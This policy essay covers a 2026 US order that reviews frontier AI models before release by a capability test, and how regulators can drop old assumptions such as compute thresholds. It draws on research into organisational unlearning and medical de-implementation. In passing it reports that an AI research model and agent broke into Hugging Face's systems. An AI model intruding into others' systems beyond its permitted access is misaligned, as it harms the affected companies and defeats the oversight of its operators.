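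The administration stopped assuming that it needed no process for seeing models early. Unlike Biden's order, the new order does not mention compute and uses a capability test as its trigger. California and New York still use a compute threshold of 10^26 operations. Germany had asked the EU to consider the same switch to a capability test, and the US government ordered it within eight weeks of the Mythos announcement. No outsider can estimate the test's hit rate or precision, so it is not known whether the test works.

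The 2026 order still times everything else around a model's release. In this respect it is weaker than the Biden order that Trump revoked, which required companies to report once they planned a training run. A developer can now volunteer a model that is still under development, but nothing in the order applies to a model the company keeps for itself, such as the research model that hacked Hugging Face in July.

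The new policy also relies on beliefs that its published text does not state:

- Cyberattacks are the danger to test for. A model that was poor at hacking but good at helping somebody make a biological weapon might not meet the order's definition.
- Thirty days is long enough. The public record contains no technical reason for that figure, which lies between the 90 days in the draft and the 14 that some in the industry wanted. A reason could have come from data on how long agencies take to patch serious flaws.
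- Open-weight models can wait. Hogue-Spears notes that Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model released in July, already scored near the top on coding and agentic tasks. Officials told companies in August that they might add open models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.
- Developers will cooperate. The order contains no penalty for a company that declines, although the export controls may have supplied one.

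None of these has a public signpost, and the order has no review date or sunset clause. It does require agencies to "maintain" the test, so the NSA's director can presumably change the threshold without a new order or a public comment period, which is much faster than a delegated act. Tech Policy Press argues that any trigger, even a classified one, needs an authority to update it, checks for changes made after training, and incident reports. The order provides the authority, but nobody outside the government and the companies can tell whether the framework provides the checks and incident reports.

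### Speed against durability

The four American measures of 2026 were all quick, and all are easy to undo.

| Measure | How quickly it came | What the public can see | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | 56 days after the Mythos announcement | The order, but not the test or the framework | Any president can revoke it |
| Export controls on Anthropic's models | Three days after their launch | Mostly Anthropic's account | The Commerce Department lifted them after 18 days |
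| Limited preview of GPT-5.6 | On the day of its launch | OpenAI's statements | OpenAI released the model widely after 13 days |
| September accord | About two months after the July incidents | The text, which Trump posted online | A company can stop complying |

The newest of these is the accord that Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, external audits and board committees to read the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of turning these steps into law.

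The accord's internal controls could reach further than the June order, because a company could apply them long before it releases a model. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the controls are supposed to monitor what models can do. The companies have agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to settle control standards and board reviews in January, Stan (2026) reported on 6 December in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. It is too early to know what the auditors will be allowed to examine.

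Fast, informal action was probably right in April and May. A model that can break into government systems is an urgent problem, and Congress could not have passed a law in eight weeks. By December, urgency was a weaker excuse for secrecy, because officials had finished the framework four months earlier and had had time to publish a summary.

The policy is also fragile because no statute backs it, especially if the other party wins the presidency, as Lewis's study of agencies suggests. The next administration might revoke the 2026 order for political reasons, as Trump did with Biden's, even if the reviews had proved useful. A published record of the reviews' findings would make revoking the order harder to justify.

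### Whether such change needs a crisis

Whether a government abandons an assumption may depend on more than whether something alarming happens. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied "focusing events", which are sudden, rare, and either harmful or a sign of greater harm to come. His *After Disaster* (1997) compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and found that they drew attention to a problem more reliably than they changed the law. Change was more likely if organised groups already had a proposal ready. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills for more than a decade before the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act 17 months later.

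Mythos fits this account well. It revealed a possible harm, and officials already had a solution available, because CAISI was testing models and Biden's order had set a precedent. The new system partly resembles the requirement Trump had revoked, though PPC Land says it mirrors it closely. Biden's order required developers to share information, while Trump's invites them to give access to the model itself. Without that earlier work, officials might have needed more than eight weeks.

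Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones give a broader explanation in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993). They argue that policy usually changes little because a small group of officials and interests controls each subject and agrees on how to see it. Large changes come in bursts, when people start to see the subject differently and other institutions take it up. They called this pattern punctuated equilibrium. Something similar happened in 2026. The White House had treated frontier AI mainly as a race with China, but after April it also saw the technology as a threat to computer security. The NSA, the Treasury and the Department of Homeland Security then gained leading roles.

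However, their history of American nuclear power also shows that change doesn't always start with a crisis. Public criticism had grown and regulation had tightened for years before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and utilities had already stopped ordering new reactors. The accident sped up the decline.

The American record on AI also shows that governments can drop rules without a crisis. An election caused Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, which was as abrupt as anything in 2026. In Europe, an approaching deadline got the Digital Omnibus through in about eight months. Elections and deadlines can both force a decision, but neither makes it likely that anyone will examine the evidence first.

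A crisis may not be enough either. The Hugging Face hack was in one respect more serious than the Mythos announcement, because an agent had broken into another company's systems. It became public shortly before officials completed their framework, which reportedly still provides for review before release. Officials may have had too little time to rewrite the framework, but there is no public sign that they have changed it since. The only response aimed at what companies do with models internally is the voluntary accord.

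## Getting an organisation to stop acting on a dropped assumption

A president can revoke an order in a day, but the officials who applied it will have the same forms, software and colleagues as before. If these still reflect the old assumption, staff may keep acting on it even after they have stopped believing it. Management researchers have studied this problem since the 1970s under the name "unlearning", mostly through case studies and surveys. Medicine offers better evidence, because researchers have run well over a hundred randomised trials of ways to get doctors to stop using practices that don't help patients.

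### Where an organisation keeps its beliefs

William Starbuck, one of the first management researchers to write about unlearning, argues that organisations remember differently from people. In an interview, *The journey of organizational unlearning* (Nguyen, 2017), he says they store what they know in places such as machines, manuals, job descriptions, hiring criteria, routines and training. These don't change when people change their minds, so somebody has to sell the machine, rewrite the manual or cancel the course.

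Forms, software, training courses, contracts and habits can each keep a dropped assumption in use, in different ways. Forms and software set defaults. If a regulator's case system sorts models by training compute, an official who opens it starts with the largest model, even if that official thinks compute is unimportant. Training courses teach the assumption to people who joined after the repeal. A consultancy with a contract to check compute estimates will keep delivering them until the contract ends, and someone at the regulator will feel obliged to read them. Habits are triggered by cues, such as a box on a screen for entering a number.

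Other organisations can also keep an old assumption in use. A company's compliance checklist may include a threshold that the regulator has dropped, and laws elsewhere may still use it. Even officials who set out to modernise a rule can accidentally carry over the old assumption, as the Commerce Department did when it converted the speed of a 1980s chip into its new unit.

### Compulsory password changes

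For years, many employers made staff change their passwords every 60 or 90 days to lock out anyone who had stolen an old password. This assumed that a thief could not guess the new password from the old one.

In 2010 Yinqian Zhang, Fabian Monrose and Michael Reiter tested this on more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina, whose users had to change their passwords every three months. Users often changed only a digit or a symbol. Given an old password and unlimited guesses, the researchers' software found the next one within three seconds in 41% of cases. For 17% of accounts, it needed fewer than five guesses.

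The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published influential advice on passwords in 2003. Its main author, Bill Burr, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2017 that he regretted much of it. He had found little data on real passwords and had relied heavily on a paper from the 1980s. In June 2017 NIST said organisations should not demand regular password changes, and should require a new password only if there was evidence that someone had compromised the old one.

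Many organisations kept requiring regular password changes. The payment-card industry's security standard still required them every 90 days, so a shop that acted on NIST's evidence could have failed an audit. The 2022 version still offers 90-day changes as one of two ways to comply when a password is the only check on a user. Microsoft's recommended Windows settings, which many companies use as a template, included password expiry until 2019.

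Understanding the evidence was not enough to change practice either. Lorrie Cranor, a password researcher, became chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission in 2016 and found that she had to change six government passwords every 60 days. She took the research to the agency's security officials. Months later, she no longer had to change two of the passwords, but she still had to change the other four.

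NIST revised its guidelines in 2025 and replaced "should not" with "shall not". Its guidelines bind federal agencies but not most companies, so the stronger wording won't end the practice everywhere.

A delay of a few months would have been reasonable, but eight years was too long. NIST also advised organisations to check new passwords against lists of common and stolen ones, and an organisation that dropped regular password changes without adding this check might have become less secure.

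### From discarding knowledge to discarding routines

Starbuck told Nguyen that the idea of organisational unlearning came from studies of companies in crisis, which he and Bo Hedberg began planning around 1973. The companies were so committed to their way of working that they often failed to see changes coming. In a 1981 chapter that later researchers usually cite as the starting point, Hedberg defined unlearning as "discarding obsolete and misleading knowledge".

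Paul Nystrom and William Starbuck argued in 1984 that an organisation must unlearn before it can learn. One of their cases was Facit, a Swedish maker of mechanical calculators whose managers misjudged how fast customers would switch to electronic ones. The company recovered after Electrolux bought it and replaced the top managers.

People may also need to discover that a belief is wrong before they can give it up. *Unlearning Ineffective or Obsolete Technologies* (Starbuck, 1996) gives the example of Sweden's armed forces, which repeatedly dropped depth charges on suspected Soviet submarines from the mid-1970s. They later concluded that minks had made some of the sounds they had taken for submarines.

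In 2008 Eric Tsang and Shaker Zahra defined unlearning as discarding old routines to make way for new ones, if any. Klammer, Grisold and Nguyen (2019) write in *Guest editorial* that researchers used to treat unlearning as part of learning but have come to see it as a separate process. The focus on routines is useful because a regulator can observe what its staff do more easily than what they believe.

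To get people to drop an old routine, Annette Kluge and Norbert Gronau emphasise removing retrieval cues, the things that prompt people to follow it. Mohammad Rezazade Mehrizi and Mojtaba Lashkarbolouki studied companies with failing business models and identified four stages. A company realises that the old model is in trouble, tries to revive it, runs a new one alongside it, and finally pushes the old one to the margins. The Commerce Department spent years in the second stage, repeatedly raising its MTOPS limit. Other researchers describe unlearning as a cycle in which people drop an old routine, try a new one and slip back.

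The right approach may also depend on whether a replacement is ready. Thomas Grisold and colleagues interviewed 24 consultants who help organisations change. When the organisation knew what it wanted instead, the consultants recommended small steps and clear instructions about what to stop doing. When it didn't, they recommended giving people time and room to experiment. A regulator with a reliable capability test could follow the first approach. A regulator that no longer trusts compute as a measure but has no good test would need the second.

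### The dispute over whether unlearning exists

In *Forget unlearning?* (2016), Howells and Scholderer argued against the whole concept of unlearning. According to them, Hedberg had claimed that psychology supports the idea that people can deliberately discard knowledge and that this helps them learn something new. They reviewed the psychological research again and found no good evidence for it. They also re-examined highly cited studies that claimed to have observed unlearning in organisations, and found that people had typically learned new facts and set an old understanding aside without deleting it. They concluded that researchers should use more ordinary terms, such as learning, theory change or discarding a practice.

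In *How the concept of organizational unlearning contributes to studies of learning organizations*, Tsang (2017) replied that his critics had seriously misquoted his work and that research on organisational learning has many of the same faults. He also cited his research on joint ventures in China in which a foreign company had taken over an existing business. He argued that these ventures had to get rid of the old firm's routines as well as learn new ones.

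Starbuck conceded more, telling Nguyen that he did not want to defend Hedberg's chapter and had always disagreed with its psychology, because he thought people could learn new things on top of old ones. But he accused the critics of treating organisations like individuals. He used "unlearning" to mean explicit actions such as ending a training programme or destroying a manual, and left others to decide whether these count as mere forgetting.

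The critics seem to be right about individuals. An official does not need to erase a belief about compute before learning to use a capability test, and probably couldn't. Starbuck's claim about organisations still holds, because people keep filling in an old form until somebody withdraws it. Howells and Scholderer can accept this too, since "discarding" a practice is one of the terms they prefer. Much of the dispute is therefore about terminology.

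Nystrom and Starbuck's stronger claim, that unlearning must come first, remains doubtful. In *Organizational learning and unlearning*, Starbuck (2017) considers case studies of organisations in serious crisis the most important research in the field. Such organisations may well have had to discard old methods before recovering, but the studies would not have included organisations that changed smoothly. Even supporters of the concept see problems. In *Stop eulogizing, complicating or straitjacketing the concept of organizational unlearning, please*, Tsang (2017) complained that colleagues were praising the idea too much and making it needlessly complicated. *Unlearning and forgetting in organizations* (Klammer and Gueldenberg, 2018) reviewed 63 works and concluded that researchers still needed to provide robust evidence.

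### Experiments and field studies

Many studies of unlearning ask managers in a single survey how much their company has unlearned and how innovative it is. *Organizational unlearning as changes in beliefs and routines in organizations* (Akgün, Byrne and colleagues, 2007) proposed measuring unlearning as changes in beliefs and routines, and many later surveys did so. But innovative companies may change their routines more often anyway, so a correlation does not show that unlearning made them innovative.

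Cornelia Niessen and Jonas Lang ran two experiments, with 66 and 105 participants, using a simulated air traffic control task. Participants learned a set of rules and were then told to forget them, to remember them, or simply to learn new ones. Those told to forget the old rules did best when they had to apply the new ones. This suggests that a regulator should tell staff explicitly what to stop doing, as well as what to start doing. However, the finding may not hold for officials who have used their rules for years, because the participants had only just learned theirs.

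In a smaller experiment, 16 people worked on a production line while researchers changed the procedure step by step. Participants found it harder to add or leave out an action than to do an existing one differently, and they tended to repeat the same mistakes. The result is only suggestive because the sample was so small, but if it holds for office work, officials may find it harder to ignore a compute figure than to use it differently.

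In the most relevant field study, Joanna Brooks, Irena Grugulis and Hugh Cook observed and interviewed 44 firefighters and 14 senior managers at 12 British fire stations. Firefighters easily gave up procedures they rarely used. They still remembered old skills and told funny stories about them, and they agreed to drop a practice only if they trusted its replacement. An official at an AI regulator who doubts a new capability test may likewise keep privately checking the compute figure.

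Almost none of this research concerns regulators. In *Organizational learning in government sector organizations*, a review for Britain's National Audit Office, Gilson, Dunleavy and Tinkler (2009) noted that most ideas about how organisations learn came from private companies, and warned against simply transferring them to government. One difference is that government lacks competition, as Pierson described.

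### Getting doctors to stop

In *What are Effective Strategies to Reduce Low-Value Care?*, Heus, van Dulmen and colleagues (2023) cite estimates that 10% to 30% of healthcare is low-value, meaning treatments and tests that bring patients little or no benefit. Medical organisations have published lists of practices that doctors should question, but Heus and colleagues report that lists alone are not enough to reduce those practices. A regulator should likewise expect that announcing a change on its website will not be enough on its own to change what people do.

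*Effectiveness of different de-implementation strategies in primary care* (Raudasoja, Parpia and colleagues, 2025) covers 140 randomised trials of ways to reduce low-value care by family doctors and other primary care staff. More than half aimed to cut antibiotic use. In 109 of the 140, the researchers randomised whole groups, such as medical practices, instead of individuals. This makes it less likely that a doctor who receives training will influence a colleague in the comparison group.

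The table compares several approaches with doing nothing. Audit and feedback means measuring what doctors do and showing them the results. Decision support means prompts or other tools that guide a doctor's choice.

| Approach | Trials | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | Estimated change in low-value care | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Educating doctors | 11 | 0.86 (0.72 to 1.03) | −10% | Low |
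| Audit and feedback | 6 | 0.82 (0.67 to 1.00) | −13% | Low |
| Educating doctors, with audit and feedback | 20 | 0.73 (0.63 to 0.84) | −23% | Moderate |
| Educating doctors, with decision support | 4 | 0.77 (0.34 to 1.77) | −16% | Very low |
| Educating doctors and patients | 10 | 0.64 (0.50 to 0.83) | −30% | Low |
| Educating doctors and patients, with audit and feedback | 5 | 0.57 (0.33 to 1.00) | −34% | Low |

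The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. Suppose 20 in 100 patients would normally get an unnecessary antibiotic. The odds are 20/80, or 0.25. With an odds ratio of 0.73, they fall to about 0.18, so roughly 15 in 100 patients would still get the drug.

The approach with the best evidence left more than three quarters of the unwanted practice in place. Combinations seem to work better than single measures, although the rows come from different trials, so they are not strictly comparable. Only 26 of the 140 trials had a low risk of bias on all six of the reviewers' criteria. Most of the 140 trials also measured the total use of a treatment, so some of the reduction may have been in care that patients needed.

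Half of the trials followed doctors for less than 287 days, so they reveal little about whether old habits return. Bonafide, Xiao and colleagues (2022) planned a trial that addresses this question, Eliminating Monitor Overuse, in babies with bronchiolitis, a lung infection. American guidelines discourage hospitals from continuously monitoring these babies' blood oxygen if they don't need extra oxygen, because the monitoring sets off many alarms without helping the babies.

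In *Sustainment of continuous pulse oximetry deimplementation* (Bonafide, 2024), researchers first measured overuse of this monitoring in 50 hospitals. They then randomised 38 hospitals to two groups. Both groups got education, audit and feedback, and one also got prompts in its electronic records. Finally, the researchers withdrew the education and feedback and continued measuring, to find out whether the prompts make the improvement last longer.

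In *Association between clinician team structure and continuous pulse oximetry overuse*, Kern‐Goldberger, Faerber and colleagues (2026) later analysed 36 of the hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, overuse was about five percentage points higher when fully qualified senior doctors had direct charge of the patient than when doctors in training did. The researchers had expected the opposite, because trainees have less experience. One possible reason is that trainees have less entrenched habits. The researchers did not randomise who cared for which baby, so other differences between the teams could explain the gap. Still, a regulator should not assume that only its junior staff need retraining.

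These effect sizes may not carry over to regulators. A family doctor decides whether to prescribe antibiotics many times a week, often alone and with a worried patient in the room. A regulator may classify only a few dozen models a year, and it can replace a form for all its staff at once. These differences could make change easier, but nobody has tested whether they do. It is safer to combine several measures and to expect some of the old practice to continue.

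### Removing the old assumption from daily work

A regulator that has lawfully replaced a compute threshold with capability tests could begin by searching for every place where the old threshold still affects its work. The entries below are hypothetical.

| Where the assumption remains | What the regulator could do |
|---|---|
| The notification form asks for FLOP on the first page and test results in an annex | Put test results first and delete the FLOP question unless another rule needs it |
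| The case system flags every model above 10^25 FLOP | Remove the flag and sort cases by test results |
| The staff manual explains how to count compute | Move those pages to an archive and state in the manual that they no longer apply |
| A consultancy earns a fee for each compute estimate it checks | End the contract or change what it covers |
| Managers report how many compute notifications staff processed | Report how many dangerous models staff found and how many they missed |
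| Job advertisements ask for experience of data-centre hardware | Ask for experience of testing models |
| Companies and other agencies use the regulator's old templates | Withdraw the templates and tell their users why |

As long as the 10^25 FLOP threshold remains in the AI Act, the European Commission could make only some of these changes. For instance, its staff could stop using the threshold to decide which models to examine first.

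Changing the software seems particularly promising, since staff can't act on a flag that has been deleted. The medical evidence on decision support is too weak to confirm this, but most decision support adds advice that a doctor can ignore, whereas deleting a flag removes the prompt.

Old metrics deserve early attention because they reward old behaviour. If managers still have to report how many notifications their staff processed, staff will spend time on notifications. The regulator should introduce the new metric on the same day as the new rule, or staff will have conflicting instructions.

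Retraining should include a short list of things to stop doing, the evidence against the old assumption, and practice on real cases. Experts in the old method may resist if they think their careers depend on it. Starbuck describes top managers in their fifties and sixties who didn't know how to rescue their companies but clung to power because they were unlikely to find equally prestigious jobs elsewhere. A regulator can reduce this resistance by offering its compute specialists other useful work, such as checking how developers run their capability tests. It should reassign people who keep applying the old rule after training and feedback.

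### Checking decisions for traces of the old rule

A regulator can check whether these steps have worked by examining its decisions. Like the hospital trial, it should take measurements before the change, while staff are getting training and feedback, and after the campaign ends. Without the first measurement, it can't tell whether the old rule's apparent influence has shrunk or was always that small.

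One method is to have reviewers rank past cases without seeing the FLOP figures. Compute may still be influencing staff if they consistently gave large models more attention than the reviewers would.

A controlled test would provide stronger evidence. Suppose 36 officials each read 20 fictional case files and decide whether the model in each file needs urgent examination. Each file has two versions, identical except that one gives the training compute as 3 × 10^24 FLOP and the other as 3 × 10^25. Each official reads only one version of each file, ten with the lower figure and ten with the higher, which gives 360 decisions for each figure. If officials marked 60% of the high-compute files and 50% of the low-compute files as urgent, the gap would be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it would be unlikely to be due to chance.

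The files would need to contain full test results, because without them it might still be reasonable for an official to use compute as a clue to capability.

Managers should then show each official the results privately, since education with feedback has the best support in the medical trials. They should also watch for less formal signs of failure:

- Staff keep a private spreadsheet of FLOP figures.
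- Decisions cite the new test, but staff ask for its results only after checking the model's size.
- New employees, who never worked under the old rule, can recite its threshold.
- Companies still design models to stay just below the old number.
- Contractors keep sending compute reports that no current decision needs.
- Officials make exceptions to the new rule mostly in cases where the old one would have given a different answer.

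None of these signs proves that the old belief persists. For example, a company might stay below 10^25 FLOP because another country still uses that number. But several signs together would justify a closer look.

### Forgetting why a safeguard existed

An organisation can also forget too much. In *Institutional Amnesia in Government*, Stark (2024) uses "institutional amnesia" to mean the failure of public bodies to recall and use what they once knew. Governments keep such knowledge in rules, files, the stories that staff tell one another, and outside organisations. When staff leave or a ministry reorganises, the procedures often survive but the reasons for them disappear. *In Praise of Organizational Forgetting* (Easterby-Smith and Lyles) likewise notes that organisations may forget why they set up particular systems and routines.

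If nobody remembers why a rule was made, officials may keep a useless one because they are afraid to touch it, or scrap a useful one because it looks pointless. Stark gives the example of coordination between agencies. After almost every disaster, an inquiry finds that agencies should have coordinated better, and for a while they do. Then memories fade, coordination starts to look like a waste of resources, and agencies cut back on it until the next inquiry recommends it again.

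Lost knowledge can be hard to recover. In the 2000s the US government needed more of a classified material, code-named Fogbank, to refurbish nuclear warheads. According to GAO, officials had kept few records of how they made it in the 1980s, and nearly all the experts had left. Relearning the process delayed the work by about a year and cost nearly $70 million. Marco Bellandi and colleagues studied groups of small specialised firms in Britain and Italy, and found that some had successfully given up old skills but could not recover them when Russian trade restrictions in 2014 made those skills necessary again.

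Compute could become useful again in the same way. Reasoning training weakened its link with capability in 2024 and 2025, but OpenAI's figures for 2026 suggest that pre-training is producing large gains again. A regulator that had dismissed everyone who could check a compute estimate would have to rebuild that skill. Keeping one or two people in practice would cost little, and they could teach others if needed.

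Stark also sees benefits in forgetting. Officials who don't feel bound by past decisions may find better solutions, and staff who move between agencies spread what they know. He doesn't think there is a general answer to how much an agency should forget. Moving staff to new jobs can therefore break old habits, but it also removes the people who remember the reasons for them.

A regulator can deal with this conflict by separating its archive from its working tools. The old threshold should disappear from forms, screens and checklists, where it would prompt people to use it. The explanation belongs in a short public record that staff consult when someone proposes a new rule. For a compute threshold, the record could include:

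- the harm the threshold was meant to prevent, and whether that harm is still possible
- why legislators chose compute and that particular number
- the evidence that the assumption had failed, including the models the threshold missed
- what now does the threshold's job
- what evidence would justify bringing it back
- who still knows how to check a compute estimate

People also have to use the record. When the regulator audits its decisions, it could ask a few officials who joined after the change to explain why the old threshold existed and why the regulator dropped it. If they can't, the regulator has lost that knowledge despite keeping the record, and they may think the next proposal for a compute threshold is a new idea.
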